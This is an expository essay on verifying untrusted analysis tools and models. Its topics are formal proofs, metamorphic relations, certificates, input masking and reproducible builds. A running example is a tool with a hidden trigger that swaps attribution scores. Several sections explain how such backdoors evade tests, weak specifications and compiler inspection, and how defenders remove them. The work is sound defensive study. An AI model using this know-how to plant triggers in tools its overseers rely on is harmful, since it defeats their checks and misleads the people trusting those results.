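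Because the user derives the formula from the delivered code, the builder can't prove something about a harmless program and ship a different one. If someone alters the code in transit, either the checker rejects the proof or the altered code still obeys the policy. The user has to trust the policy, the program that derives the formula, and the checker, which may have faults like those in Lean's kernel.

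Necula and Peter Lee tried proof-carrying code on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system. With this method, the builder supplies a proof that the program is safe. Linux's eBPF verifier also checks programs for safety today, but it usually has to work out why a program is safe without a proof from the builder.

The dishonest linear tool obeys the policy above, since it reads only weights and inputs and writes only scores.

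### What a proof can be about

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about such proofs but observes that people mean many different things by "formally verified". For an analysis tool, it helps to separate three targets, from weakest to strongest:

| Target | Example for the linear tool | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety properties | The tool never crashes and reads nothing except the weights and inputs | Crashes, damage to files, triggers that use the clock |
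| Metamorphic relations on all inputs | The scores always add up to the model's output | Any payload that breaks the relation, however rare its trigger |
| Full agreement with a specification | The score of feature i is always wᵢxᵢ | Every wrong score |

In Lean, full agreement for the linear tool takes one line:

`theorem scores_correct (w x : Fin n → ℤ) (i : Fin n) : scores w x i = w i * x i`

Under this specification, the tool's score for each feature is the feature's weight times its input, for any n whole-number weights and inputs. It is about as long as the honest program, so a user could just as well read the program. A proof saves more effort when the code is long and the specification is short. A fast sorting routine may need hundreds of lines, while its specification needs only two conditions, that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input.

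### Two runs in one proof

A crash can be detected from a single run, but checking most metamorphic relations requires comparing two. The scores (4, 1, 6) alone don't show that the dishonest tool violates locality. They have to be compared with the scores from a second run that uses a different weight for feature 2.

Many verification methods, such as the design language TLA+, deal with one run at a time. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains that TLA+ treats a system as a set of behaviors, each a sequence of states, and has operators for what is true next, always or eventually. Those operators describe a single behavior, so they can't express locality directly.

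The usual remedy, called self-composition, is to write a new program that runs the tool twice:

```
s = scores(w, x)
t = scores(v, y)
if v[j] == w[j] and y[j] == x[j]:
    assert s[j] == t[j]
```

The `assert` line stops the program if its condition is false. Running it with particular numbers is an ordinary locality test. If the builder proves that the assertion holds for all values of w, x, v, y and j, the tool satisfies locality on every input.

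For the honest tool, the proof compares the two runs pass by pass. On pass k, one run computes wₖxₖ and the other computes vₖyₖ. These products may differ for most features, but on pass j, wⱼ = vⱼ and xⱼ = yⱼ, so the two products are equal, and no later pass changes them.

For the dishonest tool, the proof has to cover four cases, because the trigger may hold in both runs, in neither, in only the first, or in only the second. When it holds only in the run with weights (3, 1, 2), feature 1 scores 4 there and 6 in the other run, so the assertion fails and no proof exists. Making the trigger rarer doesn't help the builder, because a comparison with one 64-bit number creates the same four cases as a condition that holds half the time, and the checker requires all of them.

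Both calls in the little program start with the tool in the same fresh state, so a tool that counts its calls, like the earlier Python example, would pass. The builder must either use a language like Joe-E that forbids stored values, or prove the relation for every value the tool might have stored.

Differential privacy is a practical example of a two-run relation. A program that publishes statistics adds random noise so that its results would be almost equally likely if any one person's record were missing. SampCert, a project featured on the Lean website, provides machine-checked foundations for such programs, with more than 12,000 lines of proof. Amazon uses it in a commercial service, and it generates one kind of noise more than twice as fast as an established library.

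### Which proofs exclude a trigger

A proof that the sum relation holds for all inputs does not, on its own, rule out any hidden trigger. The builder can pick any condition on the weights and inputs, compute the right scores, and swap two of them when the condition holds. Swapping leaves the total unchanged, so a short proof covers both branches.

Requiring proofs of all four original relations rules out somewhat more triggers. Reordering or scaling the weights must not switch the trigger on or off, so the builder can't use a stored list of weights as the condition. But the trigger in the running example is still allowed. The earlier argument that no test of the four relations could expose this tool becomes a proof that the tool satisfies them once the details are filled in.

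If the builder proves locality, the sum relation and the zero-weight relation, the tool can't contain a trigger, because wᵢxᵢ is the only score that satisfies all three. The user can give the checker these three proofs and the five-line argument from the last section, which together prove that the tool fully agrees with the specification. Unlike the random tests for polynomials, this method allows the tool to contain branches.

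Locality is false for models that combine features, but another set of relations can take its place. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Shapley proved that four rules permit only one division:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A member who never changes the result gets nothing.
- Members who make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
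- If two games are combined by adding their earnings, each member's shares add too.

For an attribution tool, the last rule, additivity, is a metamorphic relation across three runs. The tester runs the tool on two models and on a third whose output is the sum of theirs. The scores for the third model must equal the sum of the scores for the first two.

The dishonest linear tool fails this. With x = (2, 1, 2), the model with weights (3, 1, 2) is the sum of models with weights (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Neither smaller model meets the trigger condition, so the tool returns (6, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 4), which add up to (6, 1, 4). For the combined model, it returns (4, 1, 6) instead.

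A tool proven to follow all four rules for every model therefore could not contain a trigger. This applies only to tools that compute Shapley values exactly. SHAP often has to estimate them from samples, because the formula averages over every subset of the features, and 30 features have about a billion subsets. A proof about a sampling tool would have to bound its error and the probability that the error exceeds that bound.

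### A compression library that AI agents proved correct

In early 2026, ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that if the library compresses any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompresses the result, the original comes back. A later version replaces the fixed limit with one that the user sets.

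No amount of testing could establish this, because there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible files of 100 bytes alone. The theorem would be false if the compressor corrupted even one particular file.

However, a library whose compressor and decompressor both return their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, because the original always comes back. So would a library that compresses most files but leaves those with a secret pattern at full size. The theorem also covers only files that this library compressed, so on its own it would allow a decompressor that garbles some files from other programs. The agents' library also had to pass a test suite, which would presumably catch a program that never compressed anything, and further proofs cover parts of the compression method. But a library that misbehaves only on rare inputs could pass the tests and still satisfy this theorem.

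*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes Kiran Gopinathan's attempt to break the library. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent then used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs to try to make it crash. Sixteen fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib.

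| Where the agent looked | What it found | Relation to the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compression and decompression code | No memory faults | Inside |
| Code that reads ZIP archives | A 156-byte file that makes the program run out of memory and crash | Outside: nobody had proved anything about this module |
| Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs | A buffer overflow, in which the program writes past the end of its allotted memory | Below: the proofs assume that the runtime works |

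The overflow came from a single addition. When a program allocates n bytes, the runtime adds 24 for its own records. A malicious archive can set n to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number. The sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and reads the file into that space as though it were much larger. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that time.

Gopinathan was impressed by how well the verified part held up. If the 105 million runs are treated as random tests, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault only if it affected at least one input in about 35 million. The absence of crashes is therefore weak evidence against rarer faults, but the proofs apply to those too.

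Both faults were accidents, but they show where a hostile builder would put a trigger. The archive reader is part of the same package, so a user who heard that the library was verified might not check whether the proofs cover it. Exploiting the runtime is harder, because the builder would need to know of a fault that Lean's developers have missed.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, writing proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or one person-year for about every 435 lines of C.

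Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, and the proofs have a precise scope, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

- They cover 239 entry points, each a small test program that passes its input to one part of a library.
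- For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
- They apply to compiled programs for RISC-V processors that run as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux.

Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, checked the proofs. They run to about 180 million lines, including roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). Keles puts the project's total at a billion lines.

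The seL4 team proved that its code agrees with a full specification, while most of Anthropic's proofs establish only safety. They do not show that a library gives right answers, and they leave out threads, code that the program loads while running, and faulty hardware. A builder who knew these limits could use a 64-megabyte file as the trigger for hidden behavior. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format, and this proof is closer to the seL4 team's.

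The project also gives some of the best evidence of how much testing misses. All 123 libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for continuous fuzzing. OpenNET reports that Claude still found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files.

The words "failed assertion" matter most for analysis tools. Anthropic turned existing tests into statements about all inputs and had Claude prove them. The four-line program that checks locality is the same kind of test, so testers could in principle ask for proofs of their metamorphic relations.

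Larger or more original proofs still need people. According to Lean, Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a part of the Move programming language that checks how programs share data. The proof was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. However, Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies.

Most attribution tools are written in Python, which makes them harder to verify. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) points out that Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever its main interpreter, CPython, does. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. By November 2026 the work covered 16 percent of CPython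 and had produced 418 bug reports. Even a careful translation can differ from CPython, because the tests would probably miss a difference that appears on one input in a million.

### Proofs of too little

As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Kleppmann (2025) expected this shift in *Prediction*, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that it has happened.

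Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often verified programs carry no guarantee about their results. They followed another group's published method for having a model write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. An "ensures" clause in Dafny states what a routine guarantees. On a standard set of small tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, but 94.7 percent of those accepted had no "ensures" clause. For these programs, the verifier had confirmed only that they were well formed and would finish.

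Only 1.9 percent had a clause that referred to a definition in a separate specification. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a clause can be meaningful without such a reference. The example the method gives the model contains no "ensures" clause, which probably explains much of the result.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to prove a clause tied to a specification. Between 11 and 15 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. The most likely reason is that the specification is too weak, though other faults could contribute. They give the example of a specification for finding a list's largest number that only requires the result to be at least zero. A program could return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still have a valid proof.

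A specification can also cover too few inputs. *VERINA* (2025), a set of tasks in which models write Lean code and specifications, includes a case where a model wrote "less than" instead of "at most" in the conditions for using a program. *VERINA* counts this as an error because the theorem then leaves out a valid input. The omission was accidental, but a hostile builder could do the same on purpose. Suppose the builder of the dishonest linear tool proves that every score is right provided that the largest weight is not three times the smallest nonzero one. The proof is valid, but it excludes the case that triggers the dishonest behavior. Users should assume that the tool may do anything on inputs that fail a theorem's conditions, including size limits.

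### When nobody can write the specification

In all these cases, someone could have written a better specification, but there may not be one for "find what drives this model." Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so a tool that scores features by removing them one at a time gives both a score of zero. Shapley values give each of them half the credit. Both answers are defensible, and a proof that a tool follows one definition doesn't establish which definition the user should want. For some questions, users can check each answer separately, but they still need to know what would count as a right answer.

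One reply is that people should write the specification and leave the rest to the builder. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) divided the work this way when they verified parts of another compression library in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*. Agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, Rocq checked them, and people kept control of the specifications. This works best when a definition already exists, as it does for a file format. A specification doesn't have to be fast, so the full Shapley formula can serve as one for a tool that uses shortcuts. But nobody has a formula for the "spurious" readings that the improved Jacobian lens filters out.

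Users can also ask for proofs of partial properties, even if they do not know what the right scores are. One is a proof that the tool uses only its declared inputs, so its behavior cannot depend on anything else in its environment. Another is a proof that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the scores, which limits how rare a trigger can be.

In the linear example with inputs fixed at (2, 1, 2), changing any one weight by δ changes each of the honest tool's scores by at most 2δ. The dishonest tool violates this bound, because raising the weight of feature 2 from 1 to 1.01 raises the score of feature 1 from 4 to 6.

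Suppose another tool comes with a proof of this property but gives a score that is wrong by 2 for one set of weights. If each of the three weights moves by at most 1/8, the tool's score changes by at most 3 × 2/8 = 0.75 and the right score by at most 0.25, so the tool is still wrong by at least 1 throughout that region. Testers who draw each weight uniformly from 1 to 10 land in the region with a probability of at least (1/72)³, or about one in 373,000, so about 1.1 million tests give them a 95 percent chance of reaching it. They still have to recognize the error, which is the relation gap again. A builder also could not prove this property for a tool with a legitimate threshold, because its score jumps there.

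### Trying a specification on wrong programs

A specification that accepts a program known to be wrong is too weak, and users can find this out before anyone attempts a proof. They write several wrong tools on purpose and see which ones each candidate specification rejects:

| Deliberately wrong tool | Sum only | The four original relations | Sum, zero weight and locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns zero for every feature | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
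| Swaps the first two scores when w₁ = 412 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Divides the output equally among features with nonzero weight | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Swaps the two largest scores when the largest weight is three times the smallest | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Rare triggers are not a problem here, because whoever wrote the wrong tool knows its trigger. Vempaty and colleagues recommend a similar check called Post2Exe, which turns the promised result into a small program and runs that program on right and wrong outputs. The specification for the largest number would fail this check when tried on the list 5, 3, 7 with the output 0.

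Users can test a specification for an attribution tool on small models that they build themselves and whose workings they know. If a model ignores its fifth feature by design, a specification that lets the tool give that feature a high score is too weak. As with seeded bugs in human review, the tool's builder may think of something the tests don't cover. A specification that works on small artificial models also may not suit a large trained one.

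### Exact theorems and rounded numbers

The theorems about the linear tool assume exact arithmetic, but most analysis tools use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. With weights (1, 1, 1) and inputs (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), the honest tool returns the scores (0.1, 0.2, 0.3). In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding these scores gives 0.6000000000000001 from left to right and 0.6 from right to left. If the model and the tester add in different orders, the sum relation therefore fails even for an honest tool, so it can't be proved.

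A proof about exact arithmetic isn't enough if the tool runs in floating point, because a hostile builder can write code whose payload appears only when the computer rounds, as in the example with 2⁵³. Rounding has also broken differential privacy guarantees that hold in exact arithmetic. Ilya Mironov showed that ordinary floating-point noise can leak the data it is supposed to protect, because rounding makes some results possible for one dataset and impossible for another. SampCert avoids this problem by drawing its noise from whole numbers.

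The alternative is to prove a weaker relation, for example that the scores add up to the output within a tolerance of 0.001. Any tolerance lets the builder change the scores slightly without invalidating the proof. If the correct scores of two features are 4.0004 and 4, swapping them keeps both within the tolerance but changes which feature ranks first. A user looking for the most important feature would then get the wrong answer from a tool with a valid proof. The tool can avoid this by reporting scores as tied when they differ by less than twice the tolerance.

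## Tools whose individual answers can be checked

A user with one model to analyze only needs to check the tool's answer about that model, not prove that the tool is right about every model. If the tool has a trigger and the user's model sets it off, the wrong answer fails the check immediately. The user then knows an input that triggers the payload, which random testing might never have found.

Checking an answer from the linear tool means multiplying each weight by its input again, which takes as long as running the tool. Checking saves work only when it is much easier than finding the answer, as with formal proofs.

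### Answers that come with evidence

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with each answer, and a simple program called the checker confirms that the certificate proves the answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that decides whether the points of a network can be colored with two colors so that no link joins two points of the same color. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the coloring, and the checker looks at each link once. If the answer is no, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of links. Colors have to alternate around a loop, so in a loop of five points the first and the fifth get the same color, although a link joins them. The user has to understand why such a loop rules out a coloring, but not how the program found the loop.

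Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began to build software this way after a bug made LEDA, their library of algorithms, give wrong answers about whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. By 2010 there were certifying algorithms for more than 100 problems.

An analysis tool that ranks features can do the same. For the scores (6, 1, 4), it returns the sorted list (6, 4, 1) and the certificate (1, 3, 2), which gives each score's original place. The checker confirms that the scores never increase, that each one matches the score at its stated place, and that no place appears twice. Without the last condition, the checker would accept (6, 6, 4) with the certificate (1, 1, 3). Namjoshi and Zuck formally verified a checker of this kind that works for any sorting program in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*. Such a checker certifies only the ranking, so the scores need separate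 evidence.

Certificates can also take much less work than proving the whole program correct. Namjoshi and Zuck compare two efforts on the same kind of 1,000-line compiler step. Proving it correct for all inputs took about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year, while adding certificates took 200 lines of code and three person-weeks.

A checked certificate is evidence about the answer the tool gave on the user's own input in that run. Checking it therefore catches a wrong answer whether the cause was a rare input, the clock or a tampered compiler, provided that the checker is sound and runs as written. The user has to give the checker a separate copy of the input, because a tool that passes the input along could substitute a different one and certify the answer to that.

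### Checking a program by questioning it

Some answers have no obvious certificate. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checkers, which test one answer by running the same program on other, related inputs. As McConnell and colleagues define it, a checker almost always accepts if the program is right on every input, and almost always rejects if the answer being tested is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

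One of Blum and Kannan's checkers is for programs that decide whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. If the program answers that they differ, the checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels, and runs the program on the shuffled network and the first network. If the two original networks do differ, a correct program reports a match exactly when the coin chose the first. If they are the same, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one was chosen, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. A wrong answer passes 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million.

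McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan allow checkers to be complicated programs but still assume they are correct. This objection is fair for users who distrust a tool's builder, because a checker they cannot read is another program they would have to trust.

### Certificates from SAT solvers

Suppose an analysis tool reports that feature 5 can never change the decision of a small model that works on whole numbers. Users can write the opposite claim as a logical formula, which is true if two inputs differ only in feature 5 and get different decisions. They give the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make it true. If the solver finds some, anyone can confirm them by running the model on both inputs. If it reports that none exist, users need a proof of that.

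Many solvers can write such a proof in a format called LRAT. A small example has two variables, a and b, and four conditions:

1. a or b
2. not a, or b
3. a, or not b
4. not a, or not b

The proof that no values satisfy all four has two lines:

5. b, citing 1 and 2
6. contradiction, citing 5, 3 and 4

To check line 5, the checker assumes that b is false. Condition 1 then forces a to be true, which breaks condition 2, so b must be true. To check line 6, the checker starts with b true, from line 5. Condition 3 then forces a to be true, which breaks condition 4. The citations list the conditions to use, in order, so the checker never has to search.

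Lean's `bv_decide` tactic uses these proofs for statements about fixed-size binary numbers, such as the 64-bit numbers in ordinary programs. According to Lean's documentation, it turns the opposite of the user's statement into a circuit of logic gates, converts the circuit into conditions like those above, and runs a solver called CaDiCaL. A checker proved sound in Lean then examines the LRAT proof. The translation into a circuit is also verified, so a mistake there can't result in the solver being given an easier problem than the user's. If CaDiCaL finds values that satisfy the conditions, `bv_decide` shows them to the user as a counterexample. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that `bv_decide` solves 96 percent of a standard collection of such problems, compared with 99 percent for the best solver.

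`bv_decide` runs its checker as compiled code for speed and records the result as an axiom. Trusting the result therefore requires trusting Lean's compiler too, and people who accept only Lean's three standard axioms have to decide whether to accept this additional one.

Proofs that a formula has no solution can also be enormous. When a formula has a solution, listing a value for each variable is enough to prove it, but nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof when no solution exists. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues needed about 200 terabytes for a proof about coloring whole numbers.

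### Hiding the real input from the tool

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way in 1990 to get right answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs, without finding out which. They called it self-correction. If a function f is linear, then f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), so a user who wants f(x) can draw a random number r and compute

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The program runs on x + r and on r, but never on x. If the program is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, and x + r and r each look like a random input, the result is wrong with probability at most 2e.

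The score wx of a feature is linear in the weight w when the input x is fixed, and linear in x when w is fixed. A user of the linear tool can therefore hide both, with a random mask a for the weight and b for the input:

wx = (w − a)(x − b) + (w − a)b + a(x − b) + ab.

The first two terms add up to (w − a)x and the last two to ax, which together make wx. With several features, a and b are each a list of random numbers, with one number per feature.

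The arithmetic has to wrap around for the masks to hide anything. Take w = (3, 1, 2) and x = (2, 1, 2) again, and work modulo the prime 101, so that only remainders after division by 101 count. Suppose the user draws a = (50, 17, 88) and b = (9, 70, 33). The first weight becomes 3 − 50 = −47, which is 54 modulo 101. The user runs the tool four times on ordinary whole numbers:

| Weights | Inputs | Tool's scores |
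|---|---|---|
| w − a = (54, 85, 15) | x − b = (94, 32, 70) | (5076, 2720, 1050) |
| w − a = (54, 85, 15) | b = (9, 70, 33) | (486, 5950, 495) |
| a = (50, 17, 88) | x − b = (94, 32, 70) | (4700, 544, 6160) |
| a = (50, 17, 88) | b = (9, 70, 33) | (450, 1190, 2904) |
| Total | | (10712, 10404, 10609) |
| Remainder after division by 101 | | (6, 1, 4) |

These scores are correct, even though the dishonest tool produced them. It would have returned (4, 1, 6) if it had been run directly on the real weights. The payload never ran because the largest weight was not three times the smallest in either set of masked weights.

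Each of the four calls, taken on its own, uses uniformly random weights and inputs. If the tool is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, the chance that at least one call is wrong is therefore at most 4e. The trigger in the example compares the largest weight with the smallest nonzero one. Of the 1,030,301 possible sets of three weights from 0 to 100, it holds for 6,732 with no zero and 198 with one zero. These make up 0.67 percent of all sets, so the masked calculation fails at most 2.7 percent of the time. If the user repeats it five times with fresh masks and takes the most common answer, the failure rate drops below one in 5,000. Rare triggers, which are the hardest for testers to find, are the easiest to avoid this way. A trigger met by one input in a billion would make a masked answer wrong at most four times in a billion.

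### What masking requires of the tool

Self-correction fails if the tool is wrong on most inputs, so users have to rule that out first. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld tested for this in programs that multiply modulo a fixed number. Their tests check two metamorphic relations. The answers for x₁ and x₂ must add up to the answer for x₁ + x₂, and raising x by 1 must raise the answer by y, the number x is multiplied by. By Warmbrand's formulas, the tests need about 21,000 calls to give 99 percent confidence that the program is wrong on less than a sixteenth of inputs. After that, each answer takes 56 rounds of four masked calls. The tests find common errors and the masks avoid rare ones, which closes the coverage gap for this calculation.

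The tool must not remember earlier calls. If it stored the weights w − a from one call and a from another, it could add them and recover w. Users can prevent this by starting the tool afresh for each call or by requiring it to be written in a language like Joe-E. A tool that reads the clock can also pass the tests and behave differently later. If it then swaps the products it credits to features 1 and 2, every round gives the same wrong answer, because the false scores are linear too. But users can mix masked questions with random tests, and because the two look alike, the tool cannot use its input to behave well only on the tests.

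The MIT course notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* explain why a mask works in a finite group, a number system with finitely many elements in which every addition can be undone. For any hidden number x and any result y, exactly one mask turns x into y. If all masks are equally likely, so are all results, whatever x is. No such mask exists for ordinary numbers. For example, if a user hides a weight of 3 by adding a random whole number from −100 to 100, the result could be 103, which would reveal that the weight is at least 3.

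Whole numbers modulo any fixed number would work for the four products. Some tools, such as those that compute Shapley values, also need division, which a prime modulus allows because it gives a finite field. For a fixed list of features, Shapley values are a linear function of the model's outputs on every subset of the features. A user can therefore put those outputs in a table, add a random mask to each entry, run the tool on the masked table and on the masks alone, and subtract the second result from the first. In the loan example, each feature should get a score of ½, which is 51 modulo 101, because twice 51 leaves a remainder of 1. Neither input reveals to the tool which model the user is studying. The table needs an entry for every subset, so this is practical for 20 features but not for 100.

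### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Most trained models use decimals, so simple masks do not work for them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a substitute for models whose true answers are close to a linear function. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes, and the user wants the answer at a point that the builder may have chosen. The user then does the following:

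1. Draw a random point from the region, and a line from the chosen point through it.
2. Pick another point on the line in such a way that, taken alone, it is also evenly distributed over the region.
3. Run the model on these two points.
4. Extend the straight line through the two answers back to the chosen point.
5. Repeat with new random points and take the median.

A backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect either random point, however carefully the builder prepared the region around the chosen input. A common defense against manipulated inputs instead runs the model on many points near the chosen input, so a builder can defeat it by corrupting that whole region.

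Step 2 depends on how the user picks the two points. In a ball with ten dimensions, only one random point in 1,024 lies within half the radius of the center, but picking evenly along a line from the center would put half the points there. With the right distribution, the two points are usually close to each other and far from the chosen point, so extending the line through them to that point magnifies small errors. With n features, the error grows by a factor proportional to n. To guarantee an answer within 1 of the truth for ten features, the model has to be within 1/200 of the truth on most inputs.

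The builder can still set the answer within that margin, and this could decide a close ranking. Goldwasser and colleagues' improved version removes any systematic bias by comparing the model with some correctly labeled examples, but it also assumes that errors in the true labels are not malicious.

For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, the user needs d + 1 points on the line, and the error can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ. The linear tool's scores have degree 2 and six variables (three weights and three inputs), so the factor is about 576, which matters little if the tool's ordinary errors are in the fifteenth digit. For a function of degree 4 with 200 variables, the factor would be about 10¹⁴.

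The method works however the builder made the model, as long as the model is accurate on most inputs, which users can test with labeled data. But users also have to know that the true answers are nearly linear or polynomial, and nobody knows that for most questions about large neural networks. The result is also weaker in one respect than what the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues requires. The game requires recovering the honest model's exact answer, while the method gives an answer that would have been almost the same with or without the backdoor.

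### Evidence of presence and evidence of absence

For analysis tools in general, whether a certificate exists depends mostly on the kind of claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| This input makes the model give that output | The input | Run the model once |
| Changing feature 5 alone can flip the decision | Two inputs | Run the model twice |
| Switching off this component changes this answer | The component and the input | Run the model with and without it |
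| Feature 5 can never flip the decision | A proof that covers every input | Check each step, if the model is small enough for a proof to exist in practice |
| The model contains no feature for deception | None known | None known |

Accepting the claims in the first three rows requires little trust in the tool. For example, an AI-written program that searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves could contain any hidden trigger, but each input it reports would still be good evidence once someone ran the model on it and confirmed the misbehavior.

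But a builder that wants to protect a model has no reason to invent such inputs, and would rather have the tool report that there are none. Certificates cover only the findings a tool reports, so a tool whose certificates are all valid can still omit the most important finding.

A short certificate can prove that an item is absent from data with a known order. McConnell and colleagues give the example of looking up a number in a sorted list. The list 2, 5, 9, 14 does not contain 7, because 5 and 9 are neighbors. This certificate is valid only if the list is sorted, and confirming that means reading the whole list. A trained network has no comparable order, so this method cannot show that a feature is missing from it.

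For some models, such as random-feature classifiers, which can contain undetectable backdoors, it is infeasible to certify that no backdoor is present. An efficient tool that could certify the clean classifiers would also detect the backdoored ones, because they would fail to get a certificate, and the backdoors would then not be undetectable. Namjoshi and Zuck list how to certify machine-learning models among their open questions, since it is often unclear what a right answer would be.

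### Explanations that prove a bound

A tool can certify how often a model is right, which is more than checking one example but less than proving a claim about every input. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small models as such certificates, which they called compact proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest number in a short list.

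Running a model on every possible list proves its exact accuracy, but there are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. An explanation of how the model works can reduce the computation needed. If the explanation is that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a program can calculate from the weights how much the other numbers could interfere in the worst case. Where the right answer would still score highest, the program can count a whole group of lists as correct without running the model on any of them. A false explanation leads to a weak but still valid bound on accuracy, so users do not have to trust whoever supplied it.

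Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations of the model gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covered. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interference from all of them at once, and these allowances add up.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, including Gross, later applied the method to networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. That is a modest speedup on a task with only 14,400 inputs, and a language model has far more inputs and irregularities.

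Even a tight bound on a model's accuracy does not rule out a trigger. If a proof guarantees 99.9 percent accuracy on 16.8 million lists, the model may still be wrong on about 16,800 of them, and a builder needs only one of those lists to serve as a trigger.

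## Whether the program that runs is the one that was inspected

Certificates, formal proofs and careful reading protect users only if either the checker or the tool itself runs as written. A hidden condition that is absent from the inspected source code can come from a malicious compiler, a library that the code calls, the build scripts, or a change to the finished file that users download.

### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

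Reading the compiler's source code does not settle the matter either. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained why in three steps:

1. A program can print its own source code. It can also contain any amount of other code, which it reproduces along with the rest.
2. A compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source. In C, `\v` stands for a character whose number is 11. A programmer writes 11 in the compiler's source, compiles it once, and then replaces the 11 with `\v`. The new compiler already translates `\v` as 11, so it passes the number on whenever it compiles itself, although 11 no longer appears in the source.
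3. Thompson gave a C compiler two triggers. When it compiled the Unix login program, it made login accept an extra password that Thompson knew. When it compiled the C compiler, it inserted both triggers into the new copy, using the self-reproducing code from step 1. Thompson could then delete both from the source.

After that, anyone who recompiled the clean source with the existing compiler got the backdoor again. A compiler like this could also detect when it is compiling the linear tool and add the swap.

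David Wheeler, who later analyzed the deceptive vote counters, studied this attack in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). He reports that Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, a program used to read compiled code, so that it hid the change. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the same danger ten years before Thompson did, in a security evaluation for the US Air Force. In 2009 the Win32.Induc virus infected compilers for the Delphi language, which then infected every program they compiled.

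### Several parties build the same file

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." For the simpler case, where the compiler is honest but someone has altered the finished file, users have a straightforward remedy. A build is reproducible if the same source code, compiled in the same environment, always produces the same file, bit for bit. Users can then check a tool as follows:

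1. The builder publishes the source code, the build settings, and the exact versions of the compiler and libraries.
2. Several parties compile the source on their own computers.
3. Each party publishes a digital fingerprint of the resulting file.
4. Users run the builder's file only if its fingerprint matches the others.

If the builder publishes source code without the swap but ships a program that contains it, the fingerprints differ, so people can detect the mismatch without reading machine code.

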